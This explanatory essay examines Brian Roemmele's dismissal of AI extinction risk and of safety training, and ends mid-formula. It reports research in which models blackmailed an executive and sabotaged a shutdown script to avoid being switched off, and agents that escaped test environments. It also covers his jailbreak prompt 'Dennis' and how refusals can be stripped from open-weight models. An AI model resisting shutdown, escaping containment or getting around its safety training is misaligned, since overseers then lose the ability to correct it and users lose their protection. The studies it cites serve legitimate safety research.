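# Brian Roemmele's rejection of AI extinction warnings and of the AI safety movement

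## Who is Brian Roemmele, and which warnings about AI was he answering?

Brian Roemmele is an American technology commentator and consultant who believes people should own their AI and run it on their own hardware. He rejects predictions that AI will end in catastrophe and is impatient with what AI companies call safety. He prefers to call the technology "intelligence amplification", meaning a tool that extends a person's own mind. He aired these views at length in the spring and summer of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

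The best-known public warnings about AI appeared in the same months. The AI safety movement was behind them. It consists of researchers, institutes and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Their gravest worry is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe damage to humanity's future. Much of their technical work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

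Two long interviews set out Roemmele's side. The psychologist Jordan Peterson released the first on 15 May 2023. The other is Future Commerce's *AI Should Empower Your Workforce, Not Replace Them*, which that retail-industry podcast put out on 30 June. The Peterson transcript, at Petersonsphere, is machine-made and has no speaker labels, so it is easy to credit Roemmele with lines that belong to his host. (The remark that legislation on AI is a "red herring", for one, is Peterson's.)

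### From voice computing to "super prompts"

Roemmele came to chatbots from voice computing, which means controlling computers by speech. In about 2016 he was a guest on Future Commerce, discussing how a brand should sound when customers speak to it. He launched Multiplex Magazine in March 2017, modeling it on *Scientific American* and *Omni*. Product Hunt's *Multiplex Magazine* (2017) lists its subjects as "Voice First" technology, cryptocurrencies and quantum computing. By 2023 he was dismissing that period's voice assistants, Alexa and Siri, as "junk". His current publication, Read Multiplex, is a members' site with a forum where he and his readers develop prompts together. Much of his public profile comes from Twitter, now X, where Peterson found him.

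Peterson's attention was drawn by Roemmele's posts about prompts, the written instructions that a user gives a chatbot. Roemmele calls a prompt a "super prompt" when it is long, sometimes 2,000 or 3,000 words, and casts the model as a character in a story. In his debate prompt, for example, the user tells the model that it is a professor who moderates debates at an Ivy League university, then names a subject and two opponents (Mao and Jefferson, say) and asks for about thirty rounds of argument. The professor must catch every logical fallacy and name the debater who committed it. The debaters must defend their positions to the end but accept facts and logic from the other side. The professor then picks a winner and justifies the choice in about a thousand words. Roemmele estimated that he had run this prompt perhaps a thousand times.

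Roemmele says that a simple question sends the model down its most probable path, while an elaborate role forces it onto less likely ones. This is sound, since a language model's output depends on everything in the prompt. He also compares the technique to hypnosis and says that certain "power words" activate a model. He supports these claims with his own trials and invites scientists to try the technique themselves, which is a reasonable start, but he offers no controlled comparison.

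Another of his prompts, Dennis, is meant to get around safety training, which teaches a model to refuse some requests and behave as its developer wants. Most people call this jailbreaking. Roemmele named the prompt after Denis Diderot, who he says was jailed for compiling the French *Encyclopédie*. (Diderot was jailed in 1749, chiefly over his *Letter on the Blind*, two years before the first volume of the *Encyclopédie* appeared.) A third prompt, Ingo, has the model play Ingo Swann, a psychic who worked on a US government programme in "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places by mind alone. Roemmele had it open filing cabinets in Antarctica and enjoyed the inventive results, which he attributed to a story or two in the training data. But he also told Peterson that the real Swann had been accurate nearly 100% of the time. A review that the CIA commissioned in 1995 found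 that remote viewing had never guided an intelligence operation. Roemmele's claim about Swann reflects a loose standard of evidence, which is a reason for caution about the results he reports from his own experiments.

At least part of his income comes from advising companies. He describes his clients as very large corporations but does not name them, so outsiders cannot check the results. For one company with furious callers, he gave the customer-service staff a few opening sentences and put a mirror in front of each of them, promising to take no fee unless complaints halved. He says about a quarter of the staff left because they could not bear to look at themselves. More recently, he trained a model on everything a company had about one of its brands, including its advertising, sales numbers and press coverage, using a computer that was never connected to the internet. He says the analysis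 showed that the company was doing basically everything wrong.

He tells nervous employees that AI is a tool like the spreadsheet, which "didn't fire the accountant". He has told chief executives that a worker with AI can do the work of seven, and that the ratio would reach 13 in two years and about 3,000 in five. He insisted that the figure of seven was "not a guess", but cited no measurement for it.

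Roemmele told Future Commerce that corporations hire him even though "I have no degrees. I have no background." Peterson introduced him as an entrepreneur, scientist and artificial intelligence researcher. O'Shaughnessy (2023) begins a longer list with "scientist, researcher, analyst" in *Brian Roemmele*, the notes to an episode of the podcast *Infinite Loops*. Roemmele called himself "just a student" in one interview and one of the "rational scientific types" in the other. None of this settles whether his arguments are right, but it does mean that his technical statements have to stand on their own, and a few are shaky. For example, he told Peterson that a large language model "really can't lie", in the same conversation in which he described models inventing papers and attributing them to real scientists. One can defend the claim by saying that a lie requires intent, but anyone who relied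 on an invented paper would still have been misled. Roemmele doesn't concede that others are better qualified, and told Future Commerce near the end of their interview that "There are no experts in AI as far as I'm concerned."

### The intelligence amplifier

The project that connects his work is a personal device he calls the "intelligence amplifier". He wants it to take in every book its owner reads, every film they watch and everything they hear, from birth if possible. Sensors would add heart rate, skin response, eye movement and facial expression, so that the device could detect when its owner claims to love something but their physical reactions suggest otherwise. After the owner's death it would become the "wisdom keeper", and the heirs could talk with it about whatever the owner chose to leave open to them. It would answer in the dead person's voice. Peterson compared it to a gadget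 in a novel whose title he had forgotten, evidently Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, in which an interactive book educates a child. Roemmele agreed that the idea was very similar.

The design's two main parts are a language model, which he regards as a "reasoning engine" and a poor store of facts, and a vector database, which indexes passages by similarity of meaning. When the owner asks something, the software finds the most relevant passages from their life and passes them to the model with the question, and the model uses both to write an answer. This technique was already standard in 2023.

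He insists that all of it be local AI, which runs on the user's own hardware without sending data to a company's servers. He argues that such a record would reveal more about a person than any spouse knows, and he compares keeping it in the cloud to letting strangers into one's brain. Local AI depends on open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download and run. Roemmele, like many people, calls these models "open source". He recommended a free program named GPT4All but acknowledged that it would not impress anyone used to GPT-4. It fits on a home computer because the model file is small. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes, close to the 4-gigabyte file he described to Peterson.

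Storing a recording of a whole life is harder. Roemmele says that one petabyte, a million gigabytes, would hold continuous high-definition video of an average lifespan. That is about right, since eighty years is some 2.5 billion seconds, which leaves around 3 million bits per second, roughly what compressed streaming video needs. He has in mind holographic crystal memory, in which lasers write data into a crystal that he says would keep it for tens of thousands of years. He told Future Commerce that the technology was available, at a price of perhaps $30,000, but it had not reached consumers, and he also described it to investors as the "end game".

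In May 2023 Roemmele told Peterson that this was all at the "prototype stage" and that he was "a guy in a garage". Six weeks later he said that he could not build it alone, and that venture capitalists had turned him down because they wanted a cloud service with a monthly subscription. His is the only account of those meetings, and the investors may have had other reasons to refuse unfinished hardware. Meanwhile he was promoting the Save Wisdom project, a version that anyone could begin at home by answering a thousand questions about their life aloud into a $30 voice recorder. The idea was to load the recordings into a local model later.

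If a finished amplifier has gone on sale since, it has drawn little notice, but a different venture has drawn some. According to Priviso Live's *What if your biggest competitor had no employees?*, the notes to a South African podcast, Roemmele has run what he calls the Zero-Human Company since early 2026, with an AI as chief executive directing other AI agents. The podcast contrasted this with a finding that leading agents complete only 2.5% of real professional tasks, a figure Roemmele disputes. It matches the top score in the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects from October 2025, but newer agents have exceeded it, so the trend favors him on that point. The venture seems at odds with his advice in 2023, when he told Future Commerce that replacing a worker with AI was the "lamest" thing a chief executive could do. He might reply that nobody lost a job, since the company never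 had any staff, but a company without people is still very different from a tool that makes each person stronger.

### The three warnings

The first warning was the pause letter, published in late March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. It gave some of its reasons as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, counted the early signatures on 29 March. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, also led with Musk,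 and much of the public came to see the letter as his, although the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed too.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It proposes no policy, which helps explain who was willing to sign. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had not signed the pause letter, signed this one, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The lab heads' signatures gave the statement weight but also fed a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their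 own advantage.

More than two years later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. Under the statement, the ban would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

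Such appeals have continued in 2026. In July, staff from several rival AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to back an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" development, though they did not ask any company to slow down now (Fortune, 2026). In August, Senator Bernie Sanders went further and wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to demand a pause. Axios first reported the letter in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

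### What Roemmele said about them

Peterson released his interview with Roemmele almost seven weeks after the pause letter and two weeks before the extinction statement. Roemmele mentions in the interview a proposal that members of the US Congress introduced in late April to keep AI out of nuclear weapons launches, so he was following the news. The Future Commerce episode appeared a month after the extinction statement. He must have recorded it after the statement, because he discusses the Journal app that Apple announced on 5 June.

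Yet he names neither document in either conversation. He comes closest when he tells Peterson that he understands "some of Elon's concerns" about AI, but he doesn't say which ones. He immediately turns to privacy, which the pause letter does not cover, and asks where a user's prompts go and whether somebody could use them against the user. With Future Commerce, he touches on the letter's contents only once. The letter includes the question of whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and Roemmele, without mentioning the letter, says that the answer to misinformation is "discernment". He grants that humanity faces real dangers from technology, but says "they're not the things that people generally believe". His only comment on attempts to regulate AI is "Good luck with that."

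He may well have been more direct elsewhere. No post or article in which he answers any of the three warnings has come to light. The obvious places to look are his X account and the members' pages of Read Multiplex, and his silence in two interviews is little evidence of what he wrote in either place. Both interviews also took place before the 2025 statement. In 2023 he was answering the general alarm about AI, which he traced mostly to the movies.

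## Why does he expect no catastrophe, and does that answer the case for extinction risk?

Roemmele told Peterson that "the dystopic stuff mostly comes from the fantasies within movies". He thinks people would worry less if they read older science fiction, especially Isaac Asimov, who he says largely predicted the course AI is on and was not always bleak. He also said history shows that humanity can spend a long time in a dark period but eventually pulls itself out.

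He also finds reassurance in what a language model is. He calls it a "low resolution pixelated version" of the part of the brain that invented language, and so a mirror in which people see their own faults and greatness. To him it is also a tool, like the spreadsheet. He told Future Commerce that spreadsheets got into offices when employees brought in their own Apple II computers to run VisiCalc, and that suspicious bosses demanded the calculator tape as well. He expects AI to meet the same distrust. To him, the horrific things a chatbot might say are "just words coming out of a computer."

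His view has changed little since. In January 2026 notes for his *ReadMultiplex.com Podcast*, Roemmele says the subject is the end of work, which he expects within 5,000 days, or 13.7 years, and assures listeners that it is not "some doom-and-gloom terminator-style robot takeover". He expects a rough transition, with market turmoil and civilizations that "hover between collapse and ascension". But he thinks the outcome will be neither the dystopia nor the utopia of science fiction, again citing history.

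### What he grants

Roemmele is less complacent than those arguments suggest. He told Peterson that nobody really understands what happens in a model's hidden layers, the layers of artificial neurons between input and output. He also said that anyone who claims to know the limits of future models is guessing. He told Future Commerce that AI is a "wild horse" and that "We don't know where it's going to end up." He has said that every technologist has "blood on their hands", and gave social media as one example.

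In his darkest passage, Roemmele starts from the idea that consciousness lags about half a second behind events. He said a fast enough AI could use that half second to calculate a person's actions "like a chess game" and adjust them, with results "beyond anything Orwell would have ever thought of". He thinks corporate and government AI will very likely be more powerful than anything an individual owns, and he wants people to have local AI partly as a defense. He also sympathizes with some of Elon Musk's concerns and saw some sense in the congressional proposal on nuclear weapons.

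One of his worries is in tension with his optimistic reading of history. He told Peterson that Europe lost Greek learning for over a thousand years, and that he is "quite concerned" it could happen again through censorship and decaying digital storage. He can reconcile the two because he only claims that humanity recovers eventually, but a recovery that takes a thousand years would come too late for the forty generations who live before it.

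Most of these dangers come from people, such as a company that spies or a government that rewrites the past, but the case for extinction risk is mainly about AI that nobody controls. Peterson came close to that subject. He started with a story about a Google model that taught itself a Bangladeshi language in a morning, which was wrong, since the training data included Bengali. He then said a machine built only to answer questions might conceivably threaten someone with death to get an answer. Roemmele said this was exactly his area of study, and then talked about super prompts.

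### The case, step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest version of the case for extinction risk in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has four steps.

1. **AI systems become more capable than people.** The abilities that matter most are planning, persuasion, research and hacking. The argument does not apply to every chatbot, and in The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the introduction separates artificial superintelligence from "just simple AI". This step was more speculative in 2023 than it is now, when the best models outperform most specialists in mathematics and programming.

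2. **Training does not reliably instill the intended goals.** Developers don't write a goal into a language model. They run a process that scores its outputs and adjusts billions of parameters toward whatever scores better. Soares discussed the result in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), where the contrast is between systems that people "grow" and systems that they "craft". The trouble is that many different inner aims could produce the same good behavior during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sweetness and a desire for sex, and once they were clever enough they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

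3. **Many goals give a reason to gain resources and resist correction.** A system can achieve more of almost anything with more computers and money, and less of it if someone switches it off or retrains it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It requires no hatred of people, only a goal that their interference would set back.

4. **A failure at that level may be irreversible.** Engineers usually learn from accidents. If a badly aimed system is weaker than its overseers, they can correct it and try again, but one that is stronger could stop them. Testing it earlier helps less than one would hope, because a system that is merely biding its time would behave well while it was weak.

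Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The four steps need far less certainty than that, and one can take the argument seriously without sharing that certainty. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith split a similar argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He put 65% on powerful AI agents being feasible, 80% on strong incentives to build them, and 40% on safe ones being much harder to build than ones that only look safe. He then put 65% on some of them seeking power in damaging ways, 40% on this leading to the disempowerment of humanity, and 95% on that being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Raising both of the 40% figures to 90% would make it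 26%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to above 10%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts under Yoshua Bengio and published in February, is more cautious. It describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas, and experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

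### Does it matter that the fear came from films?

None of the four steps depends on a film. Even if everyone who feared AI got the fear from *The Terminator*, that would not make the steps any stronger or weaker, because the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true.

The history is also more complicated than Roemmele allows. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers did not really want. Roemmele's host at Future Commerce had brought up Wiener as an optimist. In Roemmele's favor, Turing cited a novel, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Asimov's work supports Roemmele less, because although Asimov mocked the fear of robots as a "Frankenstein complex", many of his plots depend on robots that follow their rules exactly and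 cause results nobody foresaw.

A better version of the argument is that films make some outcomes vivid, and people tend to overrate the probability of whatever they can easily picture. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI educator Andrew Ng's newsletter *The Batch*, says that scenarios in which AI decides to take over are "based less on science than science fiction". This bias is a good reason to discount the fears of someone whose only evidence is a film, but many worried people have other evidence. *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) reported in September that the researcher Bilal Chughtai had left with a warning that AI "has the potential to kill us all". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the median answer to a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was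 5%. Such answers are opinions, not measurements, and films may influence researchers too, but people who train these systems can also draw on their experience of the work.

### What survival so far can show

Roemmele argues from history that humanity recovers from its disasters, which challenges the fourth step. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) makes a fuller argument of this kind. It points to the "genuinely apocalyptic" dangers the world faced after 1945, and calls the risks of AI "engineering and governance problems" that testing, outside audits and clear standards can solve. It adds that aviation regulators don't need to build aircraft. That is true, but aviation became safe because investigators studied one crash after another, and according to the fourth step, AI may not allow this.

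A long period without catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war since 1945 had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one would have been 0.99^81, or about 44%. Even at 3.6% a year, the chance would have been about 5%. So the record rules out very high annual risks, but not all frightening ones. There is no such record for superintelligence, because nobody has lived with it yet.

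A further difficulty is that a species that destroys itself leaves no one to look back, so every species that examines its own past finds that it survived, however lucky it was. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that it doesn't distort the evidence and that survival counts as evidence in the ordinary way. But the nuclear arithmetic holds even if Thomas is right.

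Recoveries have also depended on people outside the disaster. In Roemmele's own example, Europe regained Greek learning because scholars in the Arab world had kept it. A global catastrophe would leave nobody outside to do that. The dangers also change over time. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a deeper understanding of the world gives people ever more power to damage it as well as to improve it. Peterson mentioned a better precedent in the same interview, though he didn't apply it to AI. Within a few thousand years of humans reaching the Americas, most of the largest mammals there were extinct. Scientists still argue over how much of this was due to hunting and how much to climate, but having survived earlier ice ages did not protect those animals.

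### From spreadsheet to agent

The tool argument bears on the second and third steps. A spreadsheet has no goals, so it has no reason to gather resources or resist correction, and the same was roughly true of the chatbot Roemmele was describing in 2023. It produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. An agent's output, however, includes commands that other software carries out. The boss with the calculator tape could check every sum, but nobody can check an agent that way if it takes thousands of actions while its owner is asleep.

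Roemmele's own Zero-Human Company gives AI far more independence than a spreadsheet has. In January 2026 he described giving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, full control of a twelve-year-old MacBook and more than six terabytes of scanned papers from a bankrupt firm. The agent downloaded hundreds of applications and asked for a debit card balance of $150. Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, acted as chief executive and held staff meetings every fifteen minutes. "I have yet to fully audit what these AI have schemed up," Roemmele wrote, adding jokingly that he thought no humans or animals had been harmed. A hobbyist's experiment on an old laptop does not threaten civilization, but people do not normally have to audit a tool to find out what it has done.

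The company's wage system illustrates the second step. Roemmele pays his agents in a unit called JouleWork, calculated as JW = E × κ × W, where E is the energy consumed, κ is a normalizing coefficient and W is the work done. He intends it to reward efficiency, but because the formula multiplies work by energy, an agent that uses more electricity to do the same work earns more. Unless κ or the way he measures W corrects for this, an agent that maximized its wages would learn to waste power. He also reports that the system "algorithmically terminated" one of about thirty agents for poor performance.

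### How agents behave in tests, and outside them

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models would harm their own employer. It put sixteen models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model had a goal from its operator and read emails revealing that an executive would shut it down that afternoon and that the same executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

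Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler experiment. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. In early runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script 79 times out of 100. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script 7 times out of 100.

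The sceptics have good replies. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the shutdown test and blamed unclear instructions, since the model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. The blackmail scenario was also contrived, because the researchers had blocked the gentler options. They knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this line of research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists relied too much on anecdotes and read human motives into their animals.

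Roemmele's mirror metaphor suggests another explanation. Human writing is full of cornered characters who turn to blackmail, and a model given that plot may just be continuing the story. I find this quite plausible for some results, but not very reassuring, because an agent with access to an email account sends the email whether or not it is playing a part. The third step, however, requires a model that keeps its aim across many situations. A model acting out a scene may drop the aim when the scene changes, and neither experiment shows that the aim persists.

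The companies' own disclosures in 2026 are harder to attribute to a contrived story. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, though both companies had every reason to contain them. A sceptic can fairly answer that an agent may cross a boundary because it pursues its assigned task too broadly, with no ambition of its own, and that hacking a system is far less serious than causing human extinction. The incidents therefore support the second step more than the third, but they are strong evidence against the idea that a model only produces words.

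The most hopeful reply accepts that some systems will go wrong. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence" if stronger forces oppose it, much as the world contains a hostile, nuclear-armed North Korea. Roemmele similarly hopes that personal AI will protect people from corporate and government AI. But this works only if the defending systems reliably serve their owners. Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, doubted on another episode of Clearer Thinking whether it even makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence.

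Roemmele believes he has dealt with that problem. An episode from December 2025 presents his "Love Equation", which he says solved alignment in 1978 and may save humanity from "an AI and Robot revolution", a danger he had earlier dismissed as movie fiction. Its principle is that every deliberate act, by any system capable of choice, amounts to giving or receiving love. He says the local models that supervise his company use it, and that he would trust his life to it. Barak rejects this sort of proposal in his list: "Alignment is not about loving humanity; it's about robust reasonable compliance." Even someone who prefers love as the goal would need a training method that reliably produces it and a way to check that it had.

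## Why does he object to the way companies make AI models safe?

Roemmele considers "safety" an Orwellian word for controlling what models say. He told Future Commerce that "We're not designed to be in safety literally our entire life", and that anyone who drives a car accepts some danger. He argued that people become creative when something unsettles them, and that a model loses this ability when its makers shield it from everything hurtful. He wrote prompts to get around the restrictions and shared them with his readers.

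His complaint contains four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Restrictions make a model less useful and less creative.
- Nobody can fully control what a model says, so society should "grow up" and stop being shocked by it.
- A model must learn what is bad to understand what is good.
- Refusals come from a filter outside the model.

### Offensive words and dangerous acts

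AI companies use "safety" to mean two things. One is stopping a model from producing text that offends people or embarrasses the company. The other is stopping a capable system from causing serious harm, whether it acts by itself or helps someone build a weapon.

Nearly all of Roemmele's examples concern offensive text. He talked to Future Commerce about brands that fear customers will "cancel" them over something a chatbot said. He also complained that ChatGPT kept reminding him it was a large language model, which he found insulting. Peterson said that when he asked ChatGPT about an Egyptian papyrus that describes a sexual episode in a battle between two gods, it found him sources but then told him the subject might conflict with its guidelines.

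Roemmele's advice to companies is sensible for this kind of problem. They should admit that the system isn't perfect and let callers reach a human whenever they need one. He adds that callers already manipulate experienced customer-service staff into breaking company rules, so nobody should expect software to be immune. That is fair, but a trick that fools a model will probably work on every copy of it, whereas one that fools an employee may fail on the next. A shop might wrongly pay a lot of refunds as a result, but the problem matters far more if the model can write malicious code or give advice on growing a virus.

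Roemmele's argument about the open web comes closest to addressing the concern that models could give dangerous help. He says a company is "being ridiculous" if it tries to stop a model from repeating information that is already there, though he makes an exception for some of what is on the dark web. Early evidence supported him. In a 2024 study for the RAND Corporation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan a biological attack as an exercise, and teams with a language model produced plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet.

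However, a model can do more than repeat web pages. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) measures practical troubleshooting knowledge that laboratories seldom publish. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Good answers still may not make a novice competent in the laboratory. In a mid-2025 trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus, and those with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete the core ones. Models have improved a great deal since then. The open-web argument was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it is a poor guide to what a company should allow now.

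### What restrictions cost

Roemmele said of OpenAI's efforts that "the more generic you make it, the less useful it becomes". Researchers have found that safety measures can make models less useful. Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023) from 250 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. GPT-4 refused far fewer, so the problem came as much from clumsy training as from the decision to restrict a model at all.

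OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after the training that made it an assistant. The model's average score on a set of multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. But the training made the model less useful in a way that exam scores don't measure. Its calibration got worse, meaning that its confidence in an answer became a poorer guide to whether the answer was right.

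The evidence on creativity also partly supports him. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that this method made outputs less varied but helped models cope with unfamiliar inputs. Companies use it to make models helpful as well as harmless, so one can't attribute the whole loss of variety to safety. It is also part of the reason a model will follow one of Roemmele's 3,000-word prompts. A model without any such training tends to continue a text instead of following the instructions in it.

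### Where a refusal comes from

The filter claim is mostly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes training the model itself to refuse. During reinforcement learning, a separate classifier graded each request and answer against a written rubric. The training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones, and adjusted its parameters accordingly. OpenAI reported that its safety work made the model 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The classifier was used during training, so the finished model needs no filter to refuse.

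Anyone can check this with the local AI that Roemmele recommends. A downloaded copy of Llama 2's chat version still refuses some requests, even with no company server between it and the user. Roemmele gave the more accurate description when he spoke to Future Commerce of "safety training" that a company has put in.

He is right, though, that the restraint can be shallow. Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found one pattern of internal activity in each model that largely determined whether it refused, and when they suppressed the pattern, the model mostly stopped refusing. So the tendency to refuse comes from inside the model, but someone who has the parameters can remove it without much damage to the model's other abilities.

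Some companies have since added real filters, mainly to block help with dangerous tasks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen the user's request and the answer. In an automated test, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Roemmele has said there is "no way under the sun" to control what a language model will say. He is right if control means a guarantee, but the effort an attacker needs also matters, and it varies a lot. In July 2026, testers attacked four leading models under identical conditions. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

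### Does a model need to learn the bad?

Roemmele compares a model to a child who has only been told what is good. Without the bad "as a reference point", he says, it could not recognize the good. He also told Future Commerce that removing bad material from the training data doesn't really work, because "If it works, it would have happened already." That argument was weak because the technology was only a few years old, and researchers have since tested this kind of filtering.

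*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Li and colleagues, partly supports him. They trained small models, each with a billion parameters, on the same clean web text of about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, in amounts from zero to 25% of the mix. The models trained on more 4chan posts wrote more toxic text by default. But they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so the researchers could steer them away from it as they wrote, with less damage to their other abilities. After steering, the models with around 10% 4chan in the mix were less toxic than those trained only on clean text. The benefit shrank at higher percentages.

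O'Brien and colleagues tried the opposite for *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The models had little knowledge of the filtered subjects, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This ignorance withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, at least ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine would need other safeguards.

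The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues taught a model to recognize an attitude, while O'Brien and colleagues withheld a skill. Similarly, a child has to learn that poisoning people is wrong but doesn't need a recipe for poison. Roemmele's claim holds for insults and prejudice, but it gives no reason to include the technical details of a pathogen.

The way bad material is presented in training also affects how a model behaves. *AI 168 Not Leading the Future*, a news roundup on the forum LessWrong, lists three papers that tested filtering against other changes to the training data. In the earliest, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues kept the bad text but labeled it as bad, which worked better than filtering it out. Betley and colleagues found something similar in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples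 of code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set. When the requests in the examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class, the effect almost disappeared.

On the 80,000 Hours Podcast in the summer of 2026, Qureshi and the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model that had learned harmless facts about one person's tastes, such as a favorite soup and composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him. Filtering would not have caught this, since the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. Roemmele could fairly cite the case as evidence that companies do not control what their models learn.

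### How far good behavior carries

He concludes that companies should not be "spending some of your best efforts in trying to control it". That follows only if those efforts achieve little, but Anthropic's researchers reported both success and disappointment in 2026.

In May, Kutasov and colleagues described experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful because it improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

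Later in the year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and Anthropic now runs production monitors based on the team's tools for translating that activity into text. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

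The May result shows that training can carry over to new situations if developers choose the right material. Lindsey's broader and more recent judgment suggests that they often don't. Occasional offensive text is tolerable, and Roemmele's advice to grow up is a reasonable response to it. Failure is much more serious in an agent that can act on its own, and that advice does not help the people the agent harms. Poor generalization is a reason to limit what such an agent may do and to work harder to control it, which is nearly the opposite of his conclusion.

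### The Love Equation and the old books

Roemmele's own method of alignment is the Love Equation. The podcast notes in which Roemmele presents it give its principle about love but no formula. The formula that circulates under his name is

dE/dt = β(C − D)E

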